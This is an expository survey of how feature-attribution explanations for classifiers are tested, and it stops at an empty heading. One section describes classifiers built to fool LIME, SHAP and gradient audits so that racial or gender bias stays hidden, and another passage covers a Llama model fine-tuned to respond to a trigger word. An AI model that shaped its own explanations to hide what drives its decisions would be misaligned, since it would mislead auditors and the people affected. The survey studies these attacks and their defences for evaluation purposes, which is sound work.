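| Method | All objects | Large objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 |
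| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Input × gradient | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The answer key is based on the assumption that the network uses the object each question asks about. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, because nothing else in the scene reveals an object's colour. Restricting the test to these questions raised the scores of the three best methods by at most 0.02.

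The scores overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the correct answers, which someone explaining a real model doesn't have. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black baseline. The ranking also depends on the scenes, since the plain gradient scores higher than Integrated Gradients when the objects are large.

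*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses simpler images to compare 16 methods on three kinds of classifier. Each 64 × 64 image contains a T-shaped or L-shaped block, or both, on a background of random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. In one task, the T always appears at the top left and the L at the bottom right. The answer key includes both places in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. In another task, the position and rotation of the shapes vary between images. An edge detector beat nearly every attribution method on this task when the background was smoothed noise. Clark and colleagues advise caution about this task because they had to make the shapes very conspicuous for the classifiers to learn it, which also helps an edge detector.

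### Cues that the model has to use

Planting a cue in natural data keeps most of the data's realism. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed photographs of birds on sky and dogs on bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal present, so it had learned to use them. The researchers compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that assigns all attribution to the background, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored only 0.06 and 0.08, although they had done far better than the other methods when Hooker and colleagues retrained their classifiers.

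Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can detect this shortcut, partly because the methods scored 0.78 to 0.98 against a more lenient answer key. But that key weights the background by the method's own map of the background without the animal. A method therefore scores well if adding the animal barely changes that part of the map, even if the map is wrong.

The strict key is flawed too, because an attribution to the animal may be correct. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone, and on both together. The model can use the background, but it may not rely on it when the animal is also visible.

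Zhou and colleagues randomly reassigned image labels, so that each image kept its label with probability r and otherwise got the opposite one. They then altered part of every image whose new label was positive, for example with a watermark or a blur. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the original content is useless for predicting the new label, so any expected accuracy above 50% must come from the alteration.

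Researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, nearly all the attribution should lie in the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with the 40% expected from a random map because the region covered 40% of the image. The methods also tended to detect a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction. Heat maps may therefore be especially misleading when a prediction depends on a feature's absence.

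If r is above 0.5, the birds also help to predict the label, so the correct share of credit for the cue is a range rather than a single value. Take a near-perfect model with r = 0.8. Its accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.8 with the birds alone, and 1 with the cue, whether or not the birds are included. Adding the cue first raises accuracy by 0.5, and adding it after the birds raises accuracy by at least 0.2. The cue's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, so it is at least 0.35. The total gain is 0.5, so the cue should get at least 0.35/0.5 = 70% of the credit. In general, the minimum share is 1.5 − r. With watermarks, SHAP's attribution to the cue fell as r rose, as it should. With the other alterations, not even SHAP showed this pattern.

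In a test on text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. A network reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. Its attention weights set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review. The articles received 8.6% of the total weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The network may have passed information about the articles to neighbouring words before applying attention. If so, the weights would still work as intended within the network, but they would not be valid as attributions.

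Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appears. In the version that responded to the trigger most reliably, removing words one at a time assigned all the attribution to the trigger word, while sampled Shapley values assigned it 67% and Integrated Gradients 4%. The perfect score is expected, because the training taught the model to behave differently when that word is missing. In a version that responded less reliably, no method assigned more than 8% to the trigger.

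### A feature that matters only to the model

Even with a fully known model and dataset, people can disagree about what belongs in the key. The clearest case is a suppressor variable, like the noise features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a target z that is +1 or −1 and two features:

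x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

Here η is noise independent of z. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly. On its own, x₂ predicts z no better than chance.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose the normal level of a blood marker for a disease differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

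To compute several attributions for one input, let z = 1 and η = 3, so the input is (4, 3), and let the noise be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | 4 | −3 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 4 | −3 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

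Interventional Shapley values fill in an unknown feature by drawing it without regard to the known features, while conditional Shapley values draw it from cases that match them. If we know only that x₁ = 4, the expected output is tanh(4/9) = 0.42, because the 4 could be a signal of 1 plus noise of 3, or a signal of −1 plus noise of 5. Learning x₂ then raises the output to 1, a gain of 0.58. Learning x₂ first does not change the expected output, so the conditional value of x₂ is the average of 0.58 and 0, or 0.29. The interventional value of x₂ is negative, so neither value is zero.

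Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version of this problem. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor, x₂, a nonzero score. The removal test also counts it as important, since removing it makes the predictions worse. The methods that give it exactly zero use the correlations in the data. The simplest is the covariance in the last row, which describes the model over the whole dataset instead of explaining a single input.

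Wilming, Budding and colleagues found the same split on 8 × 8 images in which one corner contained only signal and another only noise. They scored how well each method separated the informative pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME stayed near 0.6 even when the signal was strong, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, and the covariance method approached 1. In *XAI-TRIS*, smoothing the noise made neighbouring pixels share the same noise, which turned background pixels into suppressors, and most explanations got worse.

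One proposed minimum requirement is that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The argument is that people usually assume such an association when they read an explanation, so a method that highlights suppressors, which improve predictions without being associated with the target themselves, can mislead them.

The reply is that an attribution describes the model, not the world. The weight of x₂ is −1, so if its sensor fails and reads 0, the output jumps from 1 to 4. An engineer who saw an attribution of zero for x₂ would have no reason to check that sensor. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends interventional Shapley values on causal grounds, and Sarpong and Commey consider them the natural choice for debugging. Sarpong and Commey also cite Aas and colleagues, who object that the interventional version tests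 the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on the application.

Each side is right about a different question. The model's output depends on x₂, but x₂ alone carries no information about the target. Wilming, Budding and colleagues themselves define both the set of features that influence the model (x₁ and x₂) and the set related to the target (only x₁). An engineer checking a model needs the first set, while a scientist looking for signs of a disease needs the second. For the scientist, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the covariance idea to single predictions of non-linear models and reports fewer false positives on *XAI-TRIS* than other methods.

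The proposed requirement is too strict if it considers features one at a time. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that features can be informative together without being informative separately. One task in *XAI-TRIS* puts both shapes in every image, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Each pixel is equally likely to be light or dark in either class, so the requirement would rule out every pixel. The benchmark's key still includes the shapes, because they determine the class by construction.

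### From planted cases to natural models

A method that fails on a simple planted case has a real fault, but passing is weaker evidence that the method is sound. *AttributionLab* (2023), a fully synthetic benchmark, presents such tests as a laboratory check before deployment. Results may not carry over even from a hand-built network to a trained one. When features cancelled each other out, sampled Shapley values clearly beat Integrated Gradients on Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks but not on their trained ones, although the trained networks had not learned the rule perfectly. A method can also score well despite having other faults. The setting of layer-wise relevance propagation that scored best on CLEVR-XAI passes back only positive contributions, and Adebayo and colleagues found that methods of this type ignore changes to a network's upper layers.

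In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks trained on the 80/20 split clearly used the watermark, because their AUROC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance) was 0.92 on photographs watermarked in the same proportions but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

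Clark, Oliveira and colleagues then gave every network the same test photographs, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. The watermarked area received about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whatever the network had learned. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training or been equally common in both classes explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most attribution in networks trained without watermarks.

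Some of that attribution may be legitimate, since a network that has learned to subtract a watermark also depends on it. But this makes it hard to explain what happened when the researchers reversed the colour code so that 0 meant white instead of black. The networks were about as accurate as before, but SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. So did Integrated Gradients in two of the three conditions. It multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero it favours bright pixels under one code and dark pixels under the other.

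These findings weaken the best-known success of attribution methods, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier was using a source tag to recognize horse pictures. A method might highlight a conspicuous tag even if the classifier ignored it. The findings don't overturn that result, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed the tag's effect by editing the pictures, and the method did not highlight the tag for the other classifier, which ignored it.

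Lee and colleagues' results on images of shapes with textured backgrounds seem to show the opposite. For convolutional networks, the share of Integrated Gradients' attribution on the shape fell from 95% to 53% when some shapes appeared more often with particular backgrounds. However, Lee and colleagues used different test images for the two conditions, so Clark, Oliveira and colleagues' comparison is better controlled.

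The search is also easier in planted tests than in practice, because the evaluator knows where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often reveal shortcuts already suspected but are less effective at revealing unexpected ones.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, users train a similar model that must rely on a planted cue and check that the chosen method finds it. The watermark experiment suggests also training a second model on images where the same cue appears but is unrelated to the label. If the method highlights the cue equally for both models, but removing the cue changes only the first model's predictions, the heat map depends more on the image than on the model.

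## Scrambling the model and shaking the input

An evaluator can find out whether a heat map depends on the model at all without planting a cue. It is enough to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two ways of doing this. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers:

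1. Compute attributions for a set of inputs with the trained model.
2. Randomise the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, and compute the attributions again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new attributions are to the originals.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training data and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can do this only by memorising, so it does no better than chance on new images. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat map of a CT scan as the original network, the map could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

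Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity using rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. They also correlated descriptions of the edges in each map. Their models were an ImageNet classifier and small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized. The guided maps also resembled the output of an edge detector. Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure, however, since its SSIM on the ImageNet classifier stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation.

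For Integrated Gradients and input × gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the shape of a bird remained visible and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A small example shows why. Suppose an image has four black pixels (0) and four white pixels (1), and the gradients at the white pixels are (1, 1, −1, −1) before randomisation and (1, −1, 1, −1) after it. Input × gradient is zero at every black pixel both times because the input is zero there, so the image's outline survives. The absolute values of the two maps are identical and have a correlation of 1, but the signed maps have a correlation of 0.

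### Three objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task distorts the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, so similar maps before and after randomisation could both be correct.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should single out something that an untrained one would not. In one task, each image contains an object from one group, such as an espresso, and an object from another, such as a baboon, but only the first object determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on these tasks.

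Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. However, someone using the method to debug an ImageNet classifier on ordinary photographs still gets a map that looks nearly the same for a trained network and a random one.

The similarity measure causes a different problem, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. For a patch in maps A and B,

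SSIM = [ (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) ] × [ (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) ]

where μ is the patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and C₂ is 0.0009. If the covariance is 0.04, the second factor is 0.80. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is 0.009. Low similarity counts as a good result, so pure noise scores almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage.

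Binder and colleagues also object to starting the randomisation at the top of the network. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose half the inputs to a neuron are ten times as large as the other half. By the researchers' theorem, the chance that random weights let the small inputs outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones is at most about 3%. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map need not change much.

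These problems may explain a conflict between tests. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods in the randomisation test but clearly better in a removal test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the removal test has its own faults, so the conflict alone does not show which result is wrong. The noise problem is more decisive, because a test that gives noise the best score cannot rank methods. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects the attribution.

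### Revised tests and the meaning of a pass

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried randomising the layers from the bottom up. The networks' accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer, whether randomisation began at the top or the bottom. Yet every attribution method's explanations changed more when it began at the bottom, including those from guided backpropagation and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that had seemed almost unaffected. Chance accuracy therefore does not show that randomisation has removed what the network learned.

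Their first revision reduces noise by averaging each attribution over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. This made gradient methods look worse and narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

The second avoids comparing maps. It measures how much more complex the attribution becomes when the whole network is random:

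score = [ H(φ̂) − H(φ) ] / H(φ), with H = −Σ_b p_b ln p_b

Here φ is the original attribution and φ̂ the one from the random network. The evaluator sorts the attribution values into 100 bins, and p_b is the fraction that falls in bin b. A higher score is better, on the reasoning that a random network should produce a less orderly explanation. Random attributions score about zero, because they are equally disorderly for any model.

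Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on the new score, reversing the original result. Random attributions ranked lower than in the original test, although in some settings they still beat Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. One weakness of the score is that its bins ignore position, so it would be zero if a heat map moved from the horse to the opposite corner without changing shape. On a separate reliability scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the two revisions between 0.53 and 0.74.

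All ten attribution methods in the study changed to some degree, so all of them passed if the test is scored simply as pass or fail. A pass rules out methods that ignore the model, as an edge detector does, but it does not show that the attribution identifies the right features. For example, a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and displayed the output as a heat map would pass. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat both of the original tests as necessary but not sufficient.

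A method may also fail the test because the scrambled model's scores barely changed or because the comparison discarded meaningful signs, so both possibilities need checking before anyone blames the method. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining weather and climate models, adds a control. It randomises the weights with five different seeds and compares the random models' explanation maps with one another as well as with the trained model's. The random models share an architecture and an input but no training, so the similarity between their maps shows how much of a map comes from the architecture and input. In its tests, the random models' maps always resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses top-down randomisation but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

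### Sensitivity to small changes

The second quick check leaves the model alone and changes the input slightly. Let φ(x) be the attribution for input x, δ a small change, and r the largest change allowed:

maximum sensitivity = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

average sensitivity = mean over random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

Lower is better for both. A related measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides each change in the attribution by ‖δ‖ before taking the maximum.

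Evaluators can't try every δ, so they sample. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) used only ten random changes per image to save time, and one attribution method still took about 22 hours. The largest value among ten samples cannot exceed the true maximum, so sampling can reveal instability, but ruling it out requires a proved bound. Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by 100 divides the sensitivity by 100 without changing the ranking of the features.

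A constant attribution gets the best possible score because every difference is zero. A correct attribution can get a poor score when the model's gradient changes abruptly. Suppose a lender's risk score is the larger of two debt ratios, s(x) = max(x₁, x₂). The gradient is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1), where only the first ratio affects the score, and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01), where only the second does. Between these points, the input changes by 0.014 and the attribution by 1.41, a ratio of 100.

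Both gradients are correct. With r = 0.02, the maximum sensitivity at the first point is 1.41. The average is 0.40, because about 28% of the allowed changes make the second ratio the larger one. A method could lower both figures by giving each ratio half the credit, but its attributions would then be wrong at both points.

Instability is easier to attribute to the explanation method when the model's prediction has not changed. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore count only altered images that keep the same predicted class. They alter each image in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. Their overall score averages three comparisons of the attributions before and after the change: SSIM, rank correlation (rescaled from 0 to 1) and the overlap between the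 100 highest attributions. They tested four attribution methods on four networks, using about 70,000 images from three datasets.

The table gives the ImageNet results. The third column is the rescaled score converted back to an ordinary rank correlation. GradientSHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
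| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM ranked first for every combination of network and image collection. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse grid, often only 7 × 7 cells, absorbs small changes, which makes its maps steadier but not more accurate. They also describe the ordering from Integrated Gradients as largely preserved, which is hard to accept because the correlation before rescaling is only 0.21. The rescaled score is 0.60, but unrelated maps would score 0.50.

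The filter removed most of the data for some changes. On average, 34.5% of images kept their predicted class after noise and 30.9% after rotation, compared with 1.0% after compression, 0.8% after brightening and 0.1% after shifting. The results therefore mostly compare rotation with noise. Rotation lowered stability more, but the benchmark does not rotate the maps back before comparing them, so a faithful attribution, which should move with the object, receives a lower stability score.

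Some of the figures also conflict. The reported average share of images kept on ImageNet is 63.3%, but the highest shares reported for each of the five changes on any collection average only 41%. Grad-CAM's overall ImageNet score of 0.722 is lower than the 0.790 reported for its worst network. Grad-CAM probably does rank first consistently, but the exact scores need confirmation.

The filter is a good idea, but it is loose. If a change cuts the model's confidence from 95% to 40% without altering the top class, the filter still keeps the image, even though a different explanation may be justified.

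### Models built to mislead an auditor

A company that wants to hide how its model decides can choose the model's behaviour to mislead the attribution method, whereas random changes to the weights or the input have no such purpose.

Many of the altered inputs on which LIME and Kernel SHAP query a model look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that exploit this. A detector judges whether an input is real or artificial. Real inputs go to a biased rule, and artificial ones to a harmless rule:

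e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

The biased rule f used only race or only gender, while the harmless rule ψ used features unrelated to either. Slack and colleagues tested the idea on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. They reported that neither LIME nor SHAP identified the sensitive attribute as important for any test case. Most of the queries had reached ψ, so the explanations described a rule that would not be applied to real people.

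Computing gradients requires no artificial queries, but gradients have a similar weakness, as Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) show in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Their simplest example is a loan model with the score 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. Suppose the bank adds a third input, taxes, which are always 0.4 × income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is then zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decisions.

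For a woman with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4, both models output −0.8. The table shows input × gradient, which for a linear model equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Altered | −0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | −0.8 |

Gender determines the sign of the original model's score for her, but in the altered model gender receives only about 0.1% of the total attribution. The sum-to-output axiom holds in both rows, so checking it would not reveal the alteration. Two huge attributions that cancel should make an auditor suspicious, but a subtler alteration might not leave such an obvious sign.

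Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Real data usually occupy a thin region of the input space, the data manifold. Training fixes the model's output within that region but not how the output would change if an input left it. Suppose the region has d dimensions and the whole space has D. Then for any classifier and any chosen heat map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all real data and whose gradient map differs from the chosen one by a mean squared error of at most d/D, once both maps are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 40 independent directions, the bound would be 40/784, or about 0.05.

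The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly in such a region, but the effect also appeared in practice. Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers whose heat maps showed the number 42 whatever was in the picture. The heat maps scored about 0.8 on SSIM against the intended map, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered model affected the heat maps from gradients, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients together.

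For an auditor, then, an innocent-looking attribution is not evidence that a model is fair if the model's owner had a reason to shape the attribution. The two quick checks offer little protection. Randomising the weights tests the attribution method, not whether the model is fair, and an explanation that always points to the same harmless feature stays stable when the input changes. The auditor can check more directly by comparing the model's decisions on real records. Slack and colleagues' classifiers gave opposite predictions to people of different races or genders, so a table of outcomes by group would have exposed them without any explanation. Subtler discrimination would take more work to find, but the auditor would still be examining the behaviour that affects applicants.

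Researchers have also tried to make the attributions harder to manipulate. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the attack on the defendants' records. LIME resisted the attack until the detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) reached about 0.75, then failed sharply. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5, but gradually. Multiplying the two attributions for each feature kept the explanations more than 80% accurate up to an F1 score of about 0.75, with a slower decline afterwards. This is weak evidence of security, because *SHLIME* used detectors designed against LIME or SHAP alone, not against the combination.

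Anders and colleagues' defence removes the part of an attribution that points away from the real data. In the loan example, the original model's gradient is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the altered model's is (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Real applicants vary only in gender and income, with taxes determined by income. Projecting either gradient onto these directions of variation gives (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), so the gender bias reappears in the altered model's attribution. On images, the projected maps remained much harder to manipulate even when the researchers trained a model to alter them.

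The right directions are hard to find. For simple images, Anders and colleagues estimated them from each picture's nearest neighbours in the training data. For CIFAR-10 they had to train another network, and the procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They say that doing this for larger collections such as ImageNet is expensive and challenging. The projection also hides how the model would respond to inputs outside the real data, such as a reading from a failed sensor.

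## Testing whether explanations help people

A faithful attribution can still be useless to the person who reads it, so finding out whether it helps requires testing it with people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | nobody | a program computes a score, as in a removal test |
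| Human-grounded | usually lay people | a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one |
| Application-grounded | the intended users | their real work, or part of it |

The table lists the types of evaluation from least to most costly. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend computed scores mainly for kinds of explanation that experiments with people have already validated. They also accept such scores when a method is immature or when an experiment would be unethical. Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which explanations people can understand under time pressure.

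Most experiments give people one of four tasks: predicting the model's output, telling its right predictions from its wrong ones, finding a shortcut it relies on, or making a better decision with its help. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest asking people what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In the loan example, the refused applicant has debts and no income or savings, and a correct answer is to clear the debts. They also suggest asking people which of two explanations is better, but this measures only plausibility.

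### Predicting the model's output

People who have learned from explanations how a model works should be able to predict what it will do with new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 online participants, about 30 for each combination of task and explanation. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images came without heat maps, because a heat map can reveal the model's answer.

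One group saw no heat maps. Another saw heat maps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the model, in case any heat map makes people pay more attention. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heat maps, so a value above 1 means the explanation helped.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Two plant families, from leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
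| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow, and Grad-CAM raised people's average accuracy at predicting its answers from 62% to 82%. The model had misclassified half of the husky and fox images, so knowing the animals didn't help with these predictions. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which regions the model uses but not which features within them, so it helps little when the two classes look alike in those regions. A measure of visual similarity supported this, but three tasks are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

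The methods also differ in appearance, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the accuracy. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify a jagged line. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heat map marked the stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted it so that only part of the marked region was correct. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback.

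Cohen's d, in the table, is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Share of marked region that was correct | Mean accuracy | Cohen's d against 100% | Could name the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

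The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from 15 points worse to 2 points better. At 70% and 55%, nobody scored above 75%. Even with perfect heat maps, many participants stayed near chance, and some of those who predicted well later described the wrong pattern. The heat map showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that the shape of the line mattered.

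Newer studies try to separate learning from reading the answer off the explanation. *CoAX* (2026) tested each of its 335 participants with and without the explanation visible. It excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so its results apply to the two thirds who understood the interface. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) paid a bonus of up to £8 for accurate predictions, to encourage participants to take the task seriously.

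### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants whether a classifier had labelled images correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small regions that best support the predicted class. Others saw a map of the most prominent object, made without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

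| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Dog breeds accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made practically no difference to people's accuracy (d = 0.02), while showing them similar images raised it by almost 4 points (d = 0.5). On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation lowered their accuracy by 5 points (d = −0.46).

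These averages depend heavily on the choice of images. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of them, and in half of those cases the researchers had altered the image to fool it, so suspicious participants had an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated accuracy without the altered images, weighting the others by how often such cases occur in the original collections. For dog breeds, showing participants similar images then rose from near the bottom to first place, with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the classifier alone.

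On ImageNet, by the same calculation, every heat-map group was 6 to 8 points above the classifier alone, and the group with only confidence scores was 4 points above it. But one of the heat-map groups saw maps that did not depend on the classifier, so the extra gain is poor evidence that people had learned anything about the classifier's reasoning.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, but this task had no comparison group, and people might accept most predictions without explanations too.

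Experiments that did include such a group give better evidence of misplaced trust. Nguyen and colleagues found that when they altered dog photographs to fool the classifier, adding heat maps or similar images tended to make people accept more of its wrong labels. They cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations of text classifiers made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

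In HIVE's main task, participants saw heat maps for four possible classes, with the class names hidden, and chose the correct class. Without explanations they could only have guessed, so chance, at 25%, is a fair comparison. With Grad-CAM on bird images, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Even then, they could identify the model's predicted class 53.6% of the time. The heat maps therefore helped participants more in identifying the model's prediction than in judging whether it was right. One such study cost only $70, though designing the task took much more effort.

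### Finding a shortcut

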